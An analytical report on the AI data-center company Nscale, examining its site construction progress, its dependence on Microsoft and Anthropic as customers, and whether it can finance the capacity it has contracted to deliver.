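After a termination, Nscale could replace some of the $44.6 billion by renting the site and any chips it had bought to someone else. If a new customer paid 20% less for the same six years, Nscale would lose about $8.9 billion, plus any revenue it missed while looking for that customer. It would still owe its debt in the meantime, and lenders who had relied on Anthropic's payments might refuse to lend the rest of the money.

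Nscale has found replacement customers before. According to one report, after OpenAI withdrew from its Norwegian and British projects with Nscale in April 2026, Microsoft took over the Norwegian one and Google planned to step in at the British one. Anthropic also came to West Virginia after Microsoft left. Loughton is harder to fill because the lack of power that probably drove Microsoft away would also put off the next customer.

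## Which sites have to be delivered, and how far along are they?

Loughton's 50 MW would have been less than 4% of the capacity in Nscale's contracts. Most of the rest is at a few sites in the United States, Norway and Portugal. A third of it is at one campus in West Virginia where, in September 2026, construction of the buildings was only about to start.

### Running, contracted and potential capacity

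Nscale's contracts cover 1.37 GW, of which about 55 MW was running at the end of August. The 55 MW figure comes from press accounts, but it fits the 25,000 GPUs then running, since it works out to 2.2 kW per GPU, the same as in the plan for Loughton.

By mid-November Nscale had seven data centers and 50,000 GPUs running. ServerNews reported that Nscale did not disclose their combined power. At 2.2 kilowatts each, the GPUs would need about 110 MW, or 8% of the contracted 1.37 GW. ServerNews places 1 GW of that total at Nscale's own sites and 165 MW in shared buildings. It does not account for the remaining 200 MW or so, some of which may be at leased sites.

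Nscale switched on its latest 25,000 GPUs in two and a half months, or 10,000 a month. At that pace, the remaining 411,000 would take until the spring of 2030. To finish by the end of 2028, Nscale would need to add about 16,000 a month. Many of those would be Rubin chips, which need more power and cooling than the chips installed so far.

Monarch, the West Virginia campus, accounts for more than 8 GW of the 10 GW that Nscale advertises as potential power. Nscale also planned to expand its Texas site to 1.2 GW (Szkutak, 2025, *Nscale inks massive AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft*), so the two sites would total over 9 GW. The Information puts the cost of 1 GW of Nvidia-powered servers at more than $50 billion. Filling Monarch with these servers would therefore cost over $400 billion, excluding electricity.

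| Site | Customer | Planned size | Power source | Promised date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, West Virginia | Anthropic, for the first building | 460 MW of Rubin chips | gas engines on site | first chips in late 2027 | about to start on the buildings in September 2026 |
| Ward County, Texas | Microsoft | about 275 MW for 104,000 GB300 chips | public grid | in phases from the third quarter of 2026 | chip loan closed in August 2026 |
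| Madison, North Carolina | – | up to 40 MW | site partner's supply | – | chip loan closed in August 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft | 230 MW in two stages | hydropower | 92 MW for computers by the end of 2026 (outside projection) | under construction in August 2026 |
| Glomfjord, Norway | – | 30 MW | hydropower | – | 6.4 MW running and six months late in October 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 12,600 GB300 chips, then over 66,000 Rubin chips | public grid | early 2026 for the first order | Nscale had capacity running in Portugal by August 2026 |
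| Loughton, England | none since October 2026 | 50 MW for 23,040 GB300 chips | none yet | early 2027 | no grid power likely before the 2030s |

Without Loughton, these plans total roughly 1.26 GW. The sum is approximate because some figures cover only the computers and others the whole building, and some later stages may not be under contract. Still, the table probably covers most of the 1.37 GW.

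### How Monarch would make its own power

Monarch covers up to 2,250 acres (about nine square kilometers) near Point Pleasant in Mason County. Fidelis New Energy and 8090 Industries set up American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp) to develop it, and Nscale agreed to buy AIPCorp in March 2026. Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026) describes the project as a microgrid, a local electricity network with its own generators, which would let the data centers open without waiting for a connection to the public grid.

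According to The Information, roughly 1,000 gas-fired Caterpillar generators will produce all of the campus's electricity. Marcellus Drilling News counts 984 engines, some gas and some diesel, for three buildings. Data centers normally keep diesel engines for emergencies. If nearly all of the 984 run on gas, each would have to produce about 2 MW to reach the 2 GW Nscale plans for the first stage.

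One large gas turbine can replace a couple of hundred such engines and burn less fuel per unit of electricity. But turbine makers have long backlogs, and a developer can get smaller engines sooner and switch them on in batches. Breakdowns are also less disruptive, because a 460 MW load would need about 230 engines running at once and losing one would cut supply by less than half a percent. Some engines will always be out for maintenance, so the plant needs spares.

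Running without the public grid makes the engineering harder. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they all calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can drop and rise by many megawatts within seconds. These swings barely affect a national grid, because its other customers use far more power. At Monarch, the data center is nearly the whole load, so the engines have to match its changing demand. If they respond too slowly, the voltage and frequency drift and safety equipment starts disconnecting machines. Batteries can smooth the swings, and software can make the chips do dummy work during the pauses, but engineers have to test these systems together before a customer will accept the site.

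Fuel should be a smaller worry. At 40% efficiency, engines supplying 460 MW continuously would burn about 90 million cubic feet of gas a day. At an assumed price of $4 per million British thermal units, that would cost around $140 million a year, while Anthropic would pay up to $7.4 billion a year. The full 2 GW would need about 400 million cubic feet a day. West Virginia produces roughly 20 times that amount, but Nscale still needs pipelines to carry the gas to the site, and a late pipeline would delay every engine.

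Nscale (2026) calls Monarch the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States. West Virginia created this status with a 2025 law that lets data centers build their own gas-fired power supply and stops counties and towns from using zoning rules against them. Certification removes much of the local planning risk, but it does not replace an air permit. US law requires that permit before a company builds a large source of pollution, and opponents can challenge it.

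Monarch's opponents include the Sierra Club, an environmental group that says the campus could be one of the biggest data center polluters in the country. Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, objected that this criticism leaves out the benefits the project could bring. On the assumptions above, the first 460 MW would produce about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the full 2 GW about 8 million, as much as a big coal-fired power station. Nscale has tried to meet another common objection by promising not to use drinking water for cooling, according to Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*.

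### Can Monarch open in late 2027?

Reports about Monarch give several sizes and dates that seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

Many reports cite 1.35 GW, which is the computing capacity in Microsoft's March 2026 letter of intent. That letter did not become a contract. Three buildings the size of Anthropic's 460 MW one would hold 1.38 GW, so the letter probably covered all three.

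The 2 GW figure probably refers to the size of the power plant. The Energy Mag calls it "initial power capacity", due in the first half of 2028, although The Information describes it as computing power. Computers that draw 1.35 GW might need another 0.3 GW for cooling and other equipment. A plant without a grid connection also needs spare engines, so 2 GW would suit a campus of that size.

The letter's 1.35 GW is close to the 1.37 GW that Nscale has under contract only by coincidence. In early August, five months after Microsoft signed the letter, Nscale counted only 831 MW as active or contracted, so that count cannot have included the letter's capacity.

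Nscale plans to bring the first chips online in late 2027 and aims to have the whole 2 GW running in the first half of 2028. It needs to open only the first building to earn Anthropic's $44.6 billion. If a third of the engines were running by mid-2028, Nscale would fall far short of its public target but could still have most of the power Anthropic needs.

Anthropic may want more of the campus, however. On September 29 it used a right in its agreement to open talks about the second building, ServerNews reported. The two companies had 60 days to negotiate, and a deal would give Anthropic 15 working days to ask for talks about the third. The campus has not delivered any capacity yet, and contracts for both buildings would add about 920 MW to what Nscale has to deliver there.

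Construction was still at an early stage on September 20, when *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that the project would soon move from preparing the ground to putting up buildings and was still hiring workers. That left about 15 months until the end of 2027. Crusoe met a similar schedule at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, where it started work in June 2024 and had the first building running by September 2025. But Crusoe could also draw on the Texas grid, while Nscale has to finish a power plant at the same time as the data center.

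If each building needs a third of the 984 engines, Nscale has to install about 330 by the end of 2027, or five a week from late September 2026. Reaching 2 GW by mid-2028 would take nearly 11 a week. Neither rate looks impossible for factory-made units if Caterpillar delivers on time and there are enough electricians.

A shortage of engines would cause a gradual delay, since with 90% of them in place, Nscale could run most of the first building and hand over some blocks of chips. But a missing pipeline or air permit, or a fault in the local network's controls, could stop the whole campus. The contract may make little allowance for the cause of a delay. According to ServerNews, Anthropic can gain the right to leave without liability even if Nscale is late because of supply chain problems.

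Late 2027 is a plausible date for the first block of the 460 MW if Nscale secures the funding soon. The rest would more likely follow during 2028.

### Texas and North Carolina

Nscale's largest site for Microsoft is in Ward County, Texas, on a campus it leases from the bitcoin miner Ionic Digital. A mining site already has a large electricity supply, so Nscale avoids the wait for power that stopped Loughton. In October 2025 Nscale planned about 240 MW for the campus, but its August 2026 loan announcement lists about 275 MW for the computers alone.

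The site still needs a lot of work before Nscale can install GB300 chips there. Bitcoin machines can run in simple sheds with fans, and Texas miners often switch them off when power is scarce. GB300 chips need liquid cooling, fast networks and uninterrupted power, so Nscale has to add cooling equipment and backup power.

Early reports differed on the timetable. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Nscale would start building in the third quarter of 2026, while Szkutak reported that the 104,000 chips would arrive over 12 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. The loan that pays for the chips closed on August 31, with a month of the third quarter left, and Nscale was running no data centers in the United States that day. Any chips that began operating in Texas by the end of September can only have been a first batch.

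At the partner-operated site in Madison, North Carolina, Nscale plans up to 40 MW of computers, under 3% of the contracted capacity.

### Norway

Nscale's longest-running site is at Glomfjord, on Norway's northern coast. In October 2026, the flagship site was six months late, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Dina. A year earlier, SiliconANGLE had described Nscale as operating a Norwegian facility powered by 30 MW of hydroelectricity. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a site can have 30 MW of electricity available long before it has enough working computers to use it.

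People familiar with the project blamed the delay on slow building work, restrictions from local authorities, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026). These problems had little to do with a shortage of power. A large replacement transformer can take many months to arrive. A coolant leak can damage expensive chips, so engineers have to find the fault and retest the pipes before they restart the machines.

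Glomfjord is only about 2% of Nscale's contracted capacity, so the delay there has little direct effect. It matters more as evidence of how Nscale might handle larger sites. Nscale fell half a year behind at Glomfjord even though the site was small and had cheap power, and the first building at Monarch is 15 times as large.

The bigger Norwegian project is farther north, at Narvik. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* gives its design capacity as 230 MW, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Microsoft had signed an agreement covering the campus. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates data centers' progress partly from satellite images, still listed the site as under construction in August. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 92 MW of power for computers in the last quarter of 2026.

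The 92 MW is probably most of the first stage. When Nscale (2026) announced a $790 million financing in May, it described a possible expansion of another 115 MW, half of the 230 MW. If the first stage is the other 115 MW, that would leave 23 MW for cooling and other equipment. The banks had not committed to funding the expansion.

Nscale also signed an agreement in May to buy electricity for Narvik's first stage from the Swedish state power company Vattenfall, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. In July it set up a joint company with the local power producer Nordkraft to run the data center. A purchase agreement doesn't provide the cables and transformers needed to deliver the electricity.

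### Portugal

Nscale rents space at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, from the developer Start Campus. It planned to start work in early 2026 on 12,600 GB300 GPUs for Microsoft, and by the end of August it had capacity running in Portugal. If the whole order was in service by then, it made up about half of the 25,000 GPUs Nscale had running.

The next order is much larger. Nscale has agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin chips at Sines, in a deal that includes a second building of 200 MW, Data Centre Review reported. At 3 kilowatts per chip, the average across Nscale's contracts, the order would fill that building. Because this order needs far more new construction, the quick start with the first chips is only a rough guide to how quickly Nscale can deliver it.

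### Nscale's delivery record

Nscale has missed several of its own targets. In September 2025, it was aiming for 100,000 GPUs in Norway by the end of 2026, but in mid-November 2026 it had 50,000 running across all countries. Microsoft's replacement of OpenAI as the customer at Narvik may explain part of the shortfall. But even if Epoch AI's projection comes true, a first stage of 115 MW could run only about 52,000 GB300 chips.

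Nscale's revenue is also far below projections. Documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for an Nscale fundraising projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, according to The Information. Nscale made $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need about $1.2 billion in the last quarter to reach the 2026 projection, seven times what it made in the third. The 2027 projection looks even less realistic, since it exceeds the $18.1 billion a year from all of Nscale's contracts, and Monarch will have few chips running before 2028.

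Nscale did better in the autumn of 2026. It doubled its running GPUs in ten weeks, which is evidence that it can install chips in quantity. In November it also switched on its first servers with Rubin chips, at a site it did not name, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Its engineers therefore have about a year to learn how the new servers behave before installing them at Monarch.

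So far Nscale has done best where another company had already built much of the site. In August, four of its five data centers were in shared buildings. Most of the capacity it still owes is at sites where it has to manage more of the construction itself, and it has not yet finished a data center of 100 MW or more.

### What could hold up each site

At Loughton, Nscale could do little about grid delays. At Monarch, it controls the power supply, so it can add workers or buy more engines if the work falls behind. But it also has to pay for the plant, and it can't use the public grid as a backup if the plant is late. The Texas site already has power but needs to be converted. Norway has plenty of electricity, and the problems at Glomfjord were with construction and equipment.

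Because the causes of delay differ, one problem is unlikely to delay every site. An appeal against Monarch's air permit, for example, would not affect Narvik. But a late shipment of Nvidia chips or a shortage of liquid-cooling specialists could delay several sites at once. Nscale's managers are also spread across these projects, most of which have important deadlines between late 2026 and 2028.

The sites also differ greatly in how much money depends on them. A year's delay at Monarch would hold up 43% of the $103.4 billion, while Glomfjord could stay at 6.4 MW for another year with little effect on the total.

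## How much of the total depends on Microsoft and Anthropic?

Contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic account for $88.4 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion total, or about 85%. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole first building at Monarch for up to $44.6 billion, which is why Monarch's share is so large. Microsoft's contracts are worth up to $43.8 billion.

| Customer removed | Value lost | Value left | Share of the total left |
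|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $44.6 billion | $58.8 billion | 57% |
| Microsoft | $43.8 billion | $59.6 billion | 58% |
| both | $88.4 billion | $15.0 billion | 15% |

The calculation assumes that Nscale counted both maximums in full. The two customers' contracts are nearly the same size, but Nscale could lose the revenue from Anthropic much more suddenly, because all of it depends on one building that hasn't been built yet. The revenue from Microsoft is spread across sites in at least three countries, so a failure at one would leave the revenue from the others intact.

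Before Anthropic signed, Nscale depended mostly on Microsoft, whose $43.8 billion would have been about 86% of the $51 billion that Nscale was showing investors in early August. Other customers then accounted for about $7 billion, which roughly doubled to $15.0 billion by the end of the month. Figure AI, the robot maker, signed in those weeks and may account for much of the increase, so even this $15.0 billion could depend heavily on one young company.

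A second Anthropic contract would increase the concentration again. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026) describes a possible deal about as large as the first. Adding it to the August figures would raise Anthropic's share to 60% and the two customers' combined share to 90%.

Nscale's revenue is also concentrated. EconoTimes reported that its largest customer provided 73% of revenue in 2025 and 52% in the first half of 2026. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026) identifies the 2025 customer as Microsoft, which is a little surprising because none of the Microsoft orders Nscale had announced in 2025 was due to start before 2026. The same article puts Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue at about 67%, so heavy dependence on one customer is common among neoclouds.

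### What Microsoft has ordered

In September 2025 Microsoft signed a five-year contract worth $6.2 billion for computing at Narvik, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It covered about 52,000 GB300 chips, which works out at $119,000 per chip.

A month later Nscale announced the larger agreement for "approximately 200,000" chips. Nscale (2025) listed 104,000 for Texas, 52,000 for Narvik, 23,000 for Loughton and 12,600 for Sines, a total of 191,600. The 200,000 figure therefore included Narvik and Loughton, although Computer Weekly had described the Loughton chips as additional. This makes it somewhat more likely that Nscale also counted Loughton in its contract value.

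Press estimates of the October agreement's value differed by $10 billion. National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips* cited a Financial Times figure of up to $14 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) gave up to $24 billion. At the Narvik price of $119,000 per chip, the 116,600 chips in Texas and Portugal would be worth $13.9 billion and the full 200,000 would be worth $23.8 billion, close to the two estimates. The lower estimate therefore probably covers only the new orders in Texas and Portugal.

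Microsoft's total has since grown by about $20 billion, and the order for 66,000 Rubin chips at Sines could explain nearly all of that. Nscale has contracted for about 194,000 Rubin chips. If the other 128,000 are all for Anthropic, it would pay up to about $350,000 per chip over six years. At that price the Sines order would be worth $23 billion. Adding the GB300 orders brings Microsoft's total to roughly $46 billion with Loughton and $43 billion without it. The reported total is $43.8 billion, so this estimate is too rough to show whether it included Loughton.

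### Did Microsoft leave West Virginia?

Microsoft's March 2026 letter of intent covered 1.35 GW at Monarch, and press accounts conflict on what became of it. On August 21, SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) still listed Microsoft as the campus's anchor tenant. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google had both turned down the deal that Anthropic signed.

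The most detailed account comes from Semafor, as relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Microsoft withdrew in the summer after reviewing its data center portfolio. Google considered the same capacity but declined after examining its own capital spending plans. Anthropic then took the space. According to Bloomberg's report on the Anthropic contract, as summarized in ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026), Microsoft had also sought the site earlier.

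The later accounts are almost certainly right. The August 21 article appeared five days before news of the Anthropic contract and probably repeated the March announcement. Anthropic has since rented the first building and gained a right to open talks about the other two. Nscale could hardly have agreed to this if Microsoft still had a claim to all three.

Microsoft's withdrawal did not reduce the contract total, because Nscale had never counted the letter. But Nscale lost what would have been by far its largest deal. At the price per megawatt that Anthropic agreed to pay, 1.35 GW would be worth about $131 billion.

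### What Microsoft was free to refuse

Microsoft could leave Monarch easily because a letter of intent normally creates no duty to buy. The parties may bind themselves to keep the terms secret or to negotiate only with each other for a few months, but either can usually abandon the main deal without paying for the capacity. A developer can still show the letter to lenders and suppliers as evidence of interest, though a lender would be unwise to count on it for repayment.

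The $43.8 billion comes from statements of work, orders that specify what the supplier must deliver and what the customer will pay. Microsoft signed them between September 2025 and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). They provide for payments through December 2033 if Nscale delivers the capacity and keeps it available. The sum excludes optional extensions.

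Under the deal Nscale announced in October 2025, Microsoft had the option, but no obligation, to order another 700 MW in Texas, starting in late 2027. On November 5, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had rejected an option to more than double its Texas contract (Reuters, *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had made that decision months before the September filing and that its existing Texas contract would continue.

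That same day, Nscale corrected its year-old announcement. It now calls the statement about Microsoft's option incorrect and mentions only the site's "potential to scale up to 700MW". Nscale's correction and the Reuters source disagree on whether Microsoft ever held the option. The answer doesn't affect the contract total, because the $43.8 billion would exclude an option anyway, but it matters a good deal for Nscale's growth. At $65 million per megawatt, the average for Nscale's contracts other than Anthropic's, 700 MW would be worth about $46 billion, more than everything Microsoft has ordered so far.

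| Deal | Size | What Microsoft had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent for Monarch | 1.35 GW | probably nothing | Microsoft withdrew in the summer of 2026 |
| Reported option in Texas | 700 MW | nothing unless it placed an order | Microsoft declined before September 2026 |
| Loughton | 50 MW | terms not public | Microsoft left by October 2026 |
| Statements of work | up to $43.8 billion | pay for capacity that Nscale delivers | in force, though possibly without Loughton |

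### What Loughton says about the other sites

Loughton is the only one of these refusals in which Microsoft may have left a signed contract. It suggests that Microsoft will look elsewhere when a site is years late. It is much weaker evidence of what Microsoft would do about a delay of a few months, or about sites that already have power, such as the leased campus in Texas.

Leaving Loughton was also easy for Microsoft in practice, since no computers were running there. At Sines, where Nscale planned to start service in early 2026, Microsoft would have to move its work to other machines before it could leave, which is a reason to stay if computing power is scarce. Microsoft's remaining contracts should therefore become safer as Nscale brings each site into service, and Microsoft is more likely to drop the chips still to come in Texas and Norway than those already running.

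Still, the timing of Microsoft's decisions is discouraging. Its latest order in the September filing dates from April 2026, and it turned down Monarch and left Loughton in the following six months. The Texas refusal may date from the same period. Microsoft appears willing to keep what it has ordered while looking for growth elsewhere. Investors who expect Nscale to fill the rest of its advertised 10 GW would need to assume that other customers will buy a larger share.

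### Can Anthropic pay?

Microsoft could easily pay $43.8 billion over several years. Anthropic is younger and has far larger commitments relative to its income. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November 2, 2026 securities filing, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

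At that pace, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year. The Nscale contracts would cost it up to $7.4 billion a year, or 11% of that. Taken alone, the contracts would be affordable for Anthropic.

Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This is mildly encouraging for Nscale, because a company paying high prices for short-term capacity has a reason to want a six-year contract if the long-term price is lower.

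The bigger worry is Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its contracts with Nscale are only about 5% of that. Spread evenly over six years, the commitments would come to about $149 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's current revenue. The payments may run longer or start smaller, but Anthropic clearly signed these contracts expecting to grow a great deal.

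Anthropic's revenue might well reach $149 billion a year. It rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, and two more quarters at that rate would bring it to an annual pace of about $147 billion. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. If it fell to 10% a quarter, Anthropic would need about two years to reach $149 billion, and that would still leave nothing for staff, other costs or profit. Nscale plans to deliver its first chips in late 2027, so its contract would start during the years when Anthropic's bills are growing fastest.

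Anthropic can also raise money from investors, who valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to ServerNews. Selling new shares worth 1% of that would cover more than a year's payments to Nscale. But if Anthropic's growth disappointed investors, it would probably find raising money harder just when it needed more.

If Anthropic ran short of money, it would have to choose which suppliers to keep. Nscale's Rubin chips would be fairly new and might do more computing per dollar than older ones, which would favor Nscale. Anthropic would have less reason to keep the contract if the chips arrived late and newer ones were already available elsewhere.

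### Why large customers may be an advantage

A neocloud with 500 small customers would depend less on any one of them, but it would have a harder time building a 460 MW data center. Before lenders pay for the chips, they want committed payments that cover most of the loan. One long contract with a well-known company can provide that, while hundreds of short contracts with startups cannot.

Nscale's loans give this argument some support. Nscale announced that its Texas and North Carolina loans, which total about $3 billion, both received investment-grade ratings, meaning that a rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 and would struggle to earn such a rating on its own finances, so the ratings probably depend on the customers' payments and the chips that secure the loans. Banks also lent $790 million for Narvik, another Microsoft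 site. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because Nscale had no binding financing for the Anthropic building when it filed its prospectus.

Large customers may also be easier to replace while computing power is short. Anthropic took the space at Monarch soon after Microsoft gave it up, in a deal that nearly doubled Nscale's contract total. Nscale was discussing the unused Texas capacity with several major customers, according to the person who spoke to Reuters.

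Monarch is a less comforting example because Google, as well as Microsoft, had already turned the site down, and only a handful of companies can rent 460 MW at a time. If Anthropic left, Nscale would have to go back to Microsoft or Google, find another of the few large buyers, or divide the building among smaller customers. The site would be more attractive by then if its power plant worked, because a new customer could start soon without taking on the construction risk.

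Whether Nscale could replace a customer also depends on why that customer left. If Anthropic canceled because Nscale was late, other AI companies might still be short of chips and want the space. If it left because demand for AI had fallen, those companies would probably be cutting back too. The same fall would hurt Microsoft, which also has direct financial ties to Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Having two customers of equal size therefore protects Nscale well against a problem at one company or site, but much less against an industry-wide downturn.

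## Can Nscale pay for the sites it has promised?

Nscale's customers pay little or nothing until it delivers, so Nscale must raise the money to build first. The data center for Anthropic alone needs at least $30 billion of debt and equity, 东方财富网 reported. Nscale had no binding commitments for that money when it filed its prospectus in September 2026, and Rijo wrote that it still had no committed financing in mid-November.

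The $30 billion is about twice what investors valued Nscale at in March. It also exceeds the roughly $24 billion that would be a third of the $71 billion planning documents give for the full three-building campus. Part of the difference may be interest during construction. Nscale may also have to pay for things that all three buildings will share, such as a gas pipeline, before it can open the first.

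If Nscale spends the money between December 2026 and mid-2028, it will need about $1.7 billion a month for this one building. In the year to late September 2026, it raised about $1 billion a month for all its sites.

### What Nscale has raised so far

| Date | Funding | Amount | Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | sale of shares (Series B) | $1.1 billion | general expansion | – |
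| February 2026 | loan secured on chips | up to $1.4 billion | chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK | Nscale draws the money as it installs hardware |
| March 2026 | sale of shares (Series C) | $2.0 billion | general expansion | – |
| May 2026 | bank loan | $790 million | Narvik, Norway | – |
| August 31, 2026 | two secured loans | up to $3.05 billion | Texas and North Carolina | Nscale draws the money in stages |
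| September 25, 2026 | convertible notes | $3.36 billion | – | $1 billion was to follow in mid-November |

The March total includes $433 million that Nscale (2025) had announced the previous October. Investors had paid this money in advance for shares in a later round, so the March round brought in only about $1.6 billion of new money. The Norwegian industrial group Aker led the September 2025 round and co-led the March round with 8090 Industries, according to Nscale (2026).

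*Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) also mentions a $900 million credit facility, which brings the total to about $12.6 billion, or 42% of what the Anthropic building needs. But every loan in the table is for another site, and Nscale has already spent part of the rest. Only the money from shares and notes could go to West Virginia, and that money also has to cover Nscale's losses.

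The Next Web reported the proposed terms of the convertible notes in early September, while talks continued. The notes would convert into shares at a double-digit discount to the IPO price. The discount would narrow as Nscale's valuation rose and stop adjusting at $30 billion. At a 20% discount, for example, holders of all $3.36 billion in notes would receive shares worth $4.2 billion, with the extra $840 million coming at the expense of other shareholders. Conversion would remove debt from Nscale's books but bring in no new cash, and the notes presumably remain debt until an IPO.

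The hedge fund Third Point led the $3.36 billion round, which was slightly less than the $3.5 billion Nscale wanted, according to Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026). Nscale received $2.36 billion at closing, and Nvidia was to pay another $1 billion in mid-November, according to 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026).

Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that the November amendment put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion, twice the sum in the first filing. Nvidia therefore probably paid $1 billion at closing and owed the other half, which leaves about $1.36 billion from other investors. That fits the original plan of $2 billion from Nvidia and up to $1.5 billion from others. About 60% of the money thus comes from a company that will get much of it back when Nscale buys chips, so the deal is weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests.

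Press reports up to early December did not say whether Nvidia's second $1 billion had arrived. The November amendment appeared on the 12th, just before the payment was due. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same day, and The Information reported that investors expected Nvidia to slow its dealmaking. Huang was back in the job on November 23, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). A signed commitment would not normally lapse because a chief executive left, but Nvidia had not yet committed to the credit backing it was considering for the Anthropic site, so that backing was more at risk.

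### Why a loan commitment is not cash

Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June 2026. By then it had announced the $1.4 billion chip loan and the $790 million for Narvik, so it had drawn at most about 6% of their combined total.

Three months later the debt was $5.5 billion. If Nscale counts the notes at face value, they account for $2.36 billion of the increase, and other borrowing for about $3.0 billion. At an assumed 9%, interest on that $3.0 billion would be $270 million a year, or 40% of Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue. The new chips should bring in more revenue as customers accept them, but the interest starts as soon as Nscale draws the loans.

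Nscale may have had $2 billion to $3 billion left to draw on its loans at the end of September, but it can't simply move that money to West Virginia. Lenders approve a loan for particular equipment and customers, and release the money as the borrower meets agreed milestones, such as receiving chips or completing a building.

### How lenders finance a data center

A loan of this kind usually starts with a customer contract. The developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one project, to hold the contract, own the chips and borrow the money. In Texas, for example, the borrower is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. If the project fails, the lenders can take over its contract and equipment, but they often have only a limited claim on the parent company.

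The lenders then estimate how much the customer will pay, subtract running costs and work out how much debt the remaining cash could repay with a margin for safety. The owners normally have to provide the rest of the project's cost as equity, which absorbs the first losses. Nscale (2026) followed this pattern in February, when it said its chip loan would finance "a portion" of its purchases. Most of that loan was for customers that had already signed contracts. Funds of PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, which are investment managers rather than banks, led the lending. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* says more AI data-center companies are borrowing from such funds instead of relying only on selling shares.

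Chips alone are poor security because they lose value quickly. Suppose a lender advances $80 million against $100 million of chips, and the borrower repays $16 million a year. If the chips lose 35% of their value each year, they will be worth about $42 million after two years, when the borrower still owes $48 million. The lender would lose money if it had to sell them then, even before selling costs, so it is relying mainly on the customer to keep paying.

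The two August loans would leave the owner to pay very different shares of the chip cost. The West Virginia planning documents imply that chips cost about $35 million per megawatt. At that price, chips for the 40 MW North Carolina site would cost $1.4 billion, and the $1.2 billion loan would cover most of that. Chips for 275 MW in Texas would cost about $9.6 billion, and the $1.85 billion loan would cover only a fifth. Many of the Texas chips are GB300s, which are probably cheaper than the Rubin chips planned for West Virginia, but even at half the price the loan would cover less than 40%.

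Nscale has not explained where the rest of the money for Texas will come from. Microsoft might be paying in advance or buying some of the chips itself, or Nscale might plan further loans. If Nscale has to find several billion dollars more for Texas, that project will compete with West Virginia for the same money. The Texas loan may have received an investment-grade rating partly because it is small relative to the equipment, so the rating is limited evidence that lenders would provide most of the $30 billion on similar terms. The Energy Mag noted that Nscale did not disclose the two loans' interest rates, maturities or exact ratings.

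### How much of the $30 billion could be debt?

Anthropic would pay up to $7.4 billion a year. In Nscale's illustrative figures for investors, about 75% of revenue was left after running costs. At that rate, the Anthropic building would produce about $5.6 billion a year for lenders and owners. The table below assumes a cost of $30 billion and a 9% loan that Nscale repays in equal yearly amounts over the six-year contract.

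| Loan | Equity | Yearly loan payment | Cash available for each $1 due |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | $6 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.04 |
| $21 billion | $9 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.19 |
| $18 billion | $12 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.39 |

Lenders commonly want at least $1.20 or $1.30 of income for each dollar of debt payments due, in case equipment breaks down or costs rise. A loan of $24 billion leaves almost no room for either. On these assumptions, Nscale would need about $9 billion to $12 billion of equity for this one building. It raised $3.1 billion from its last two share sales.

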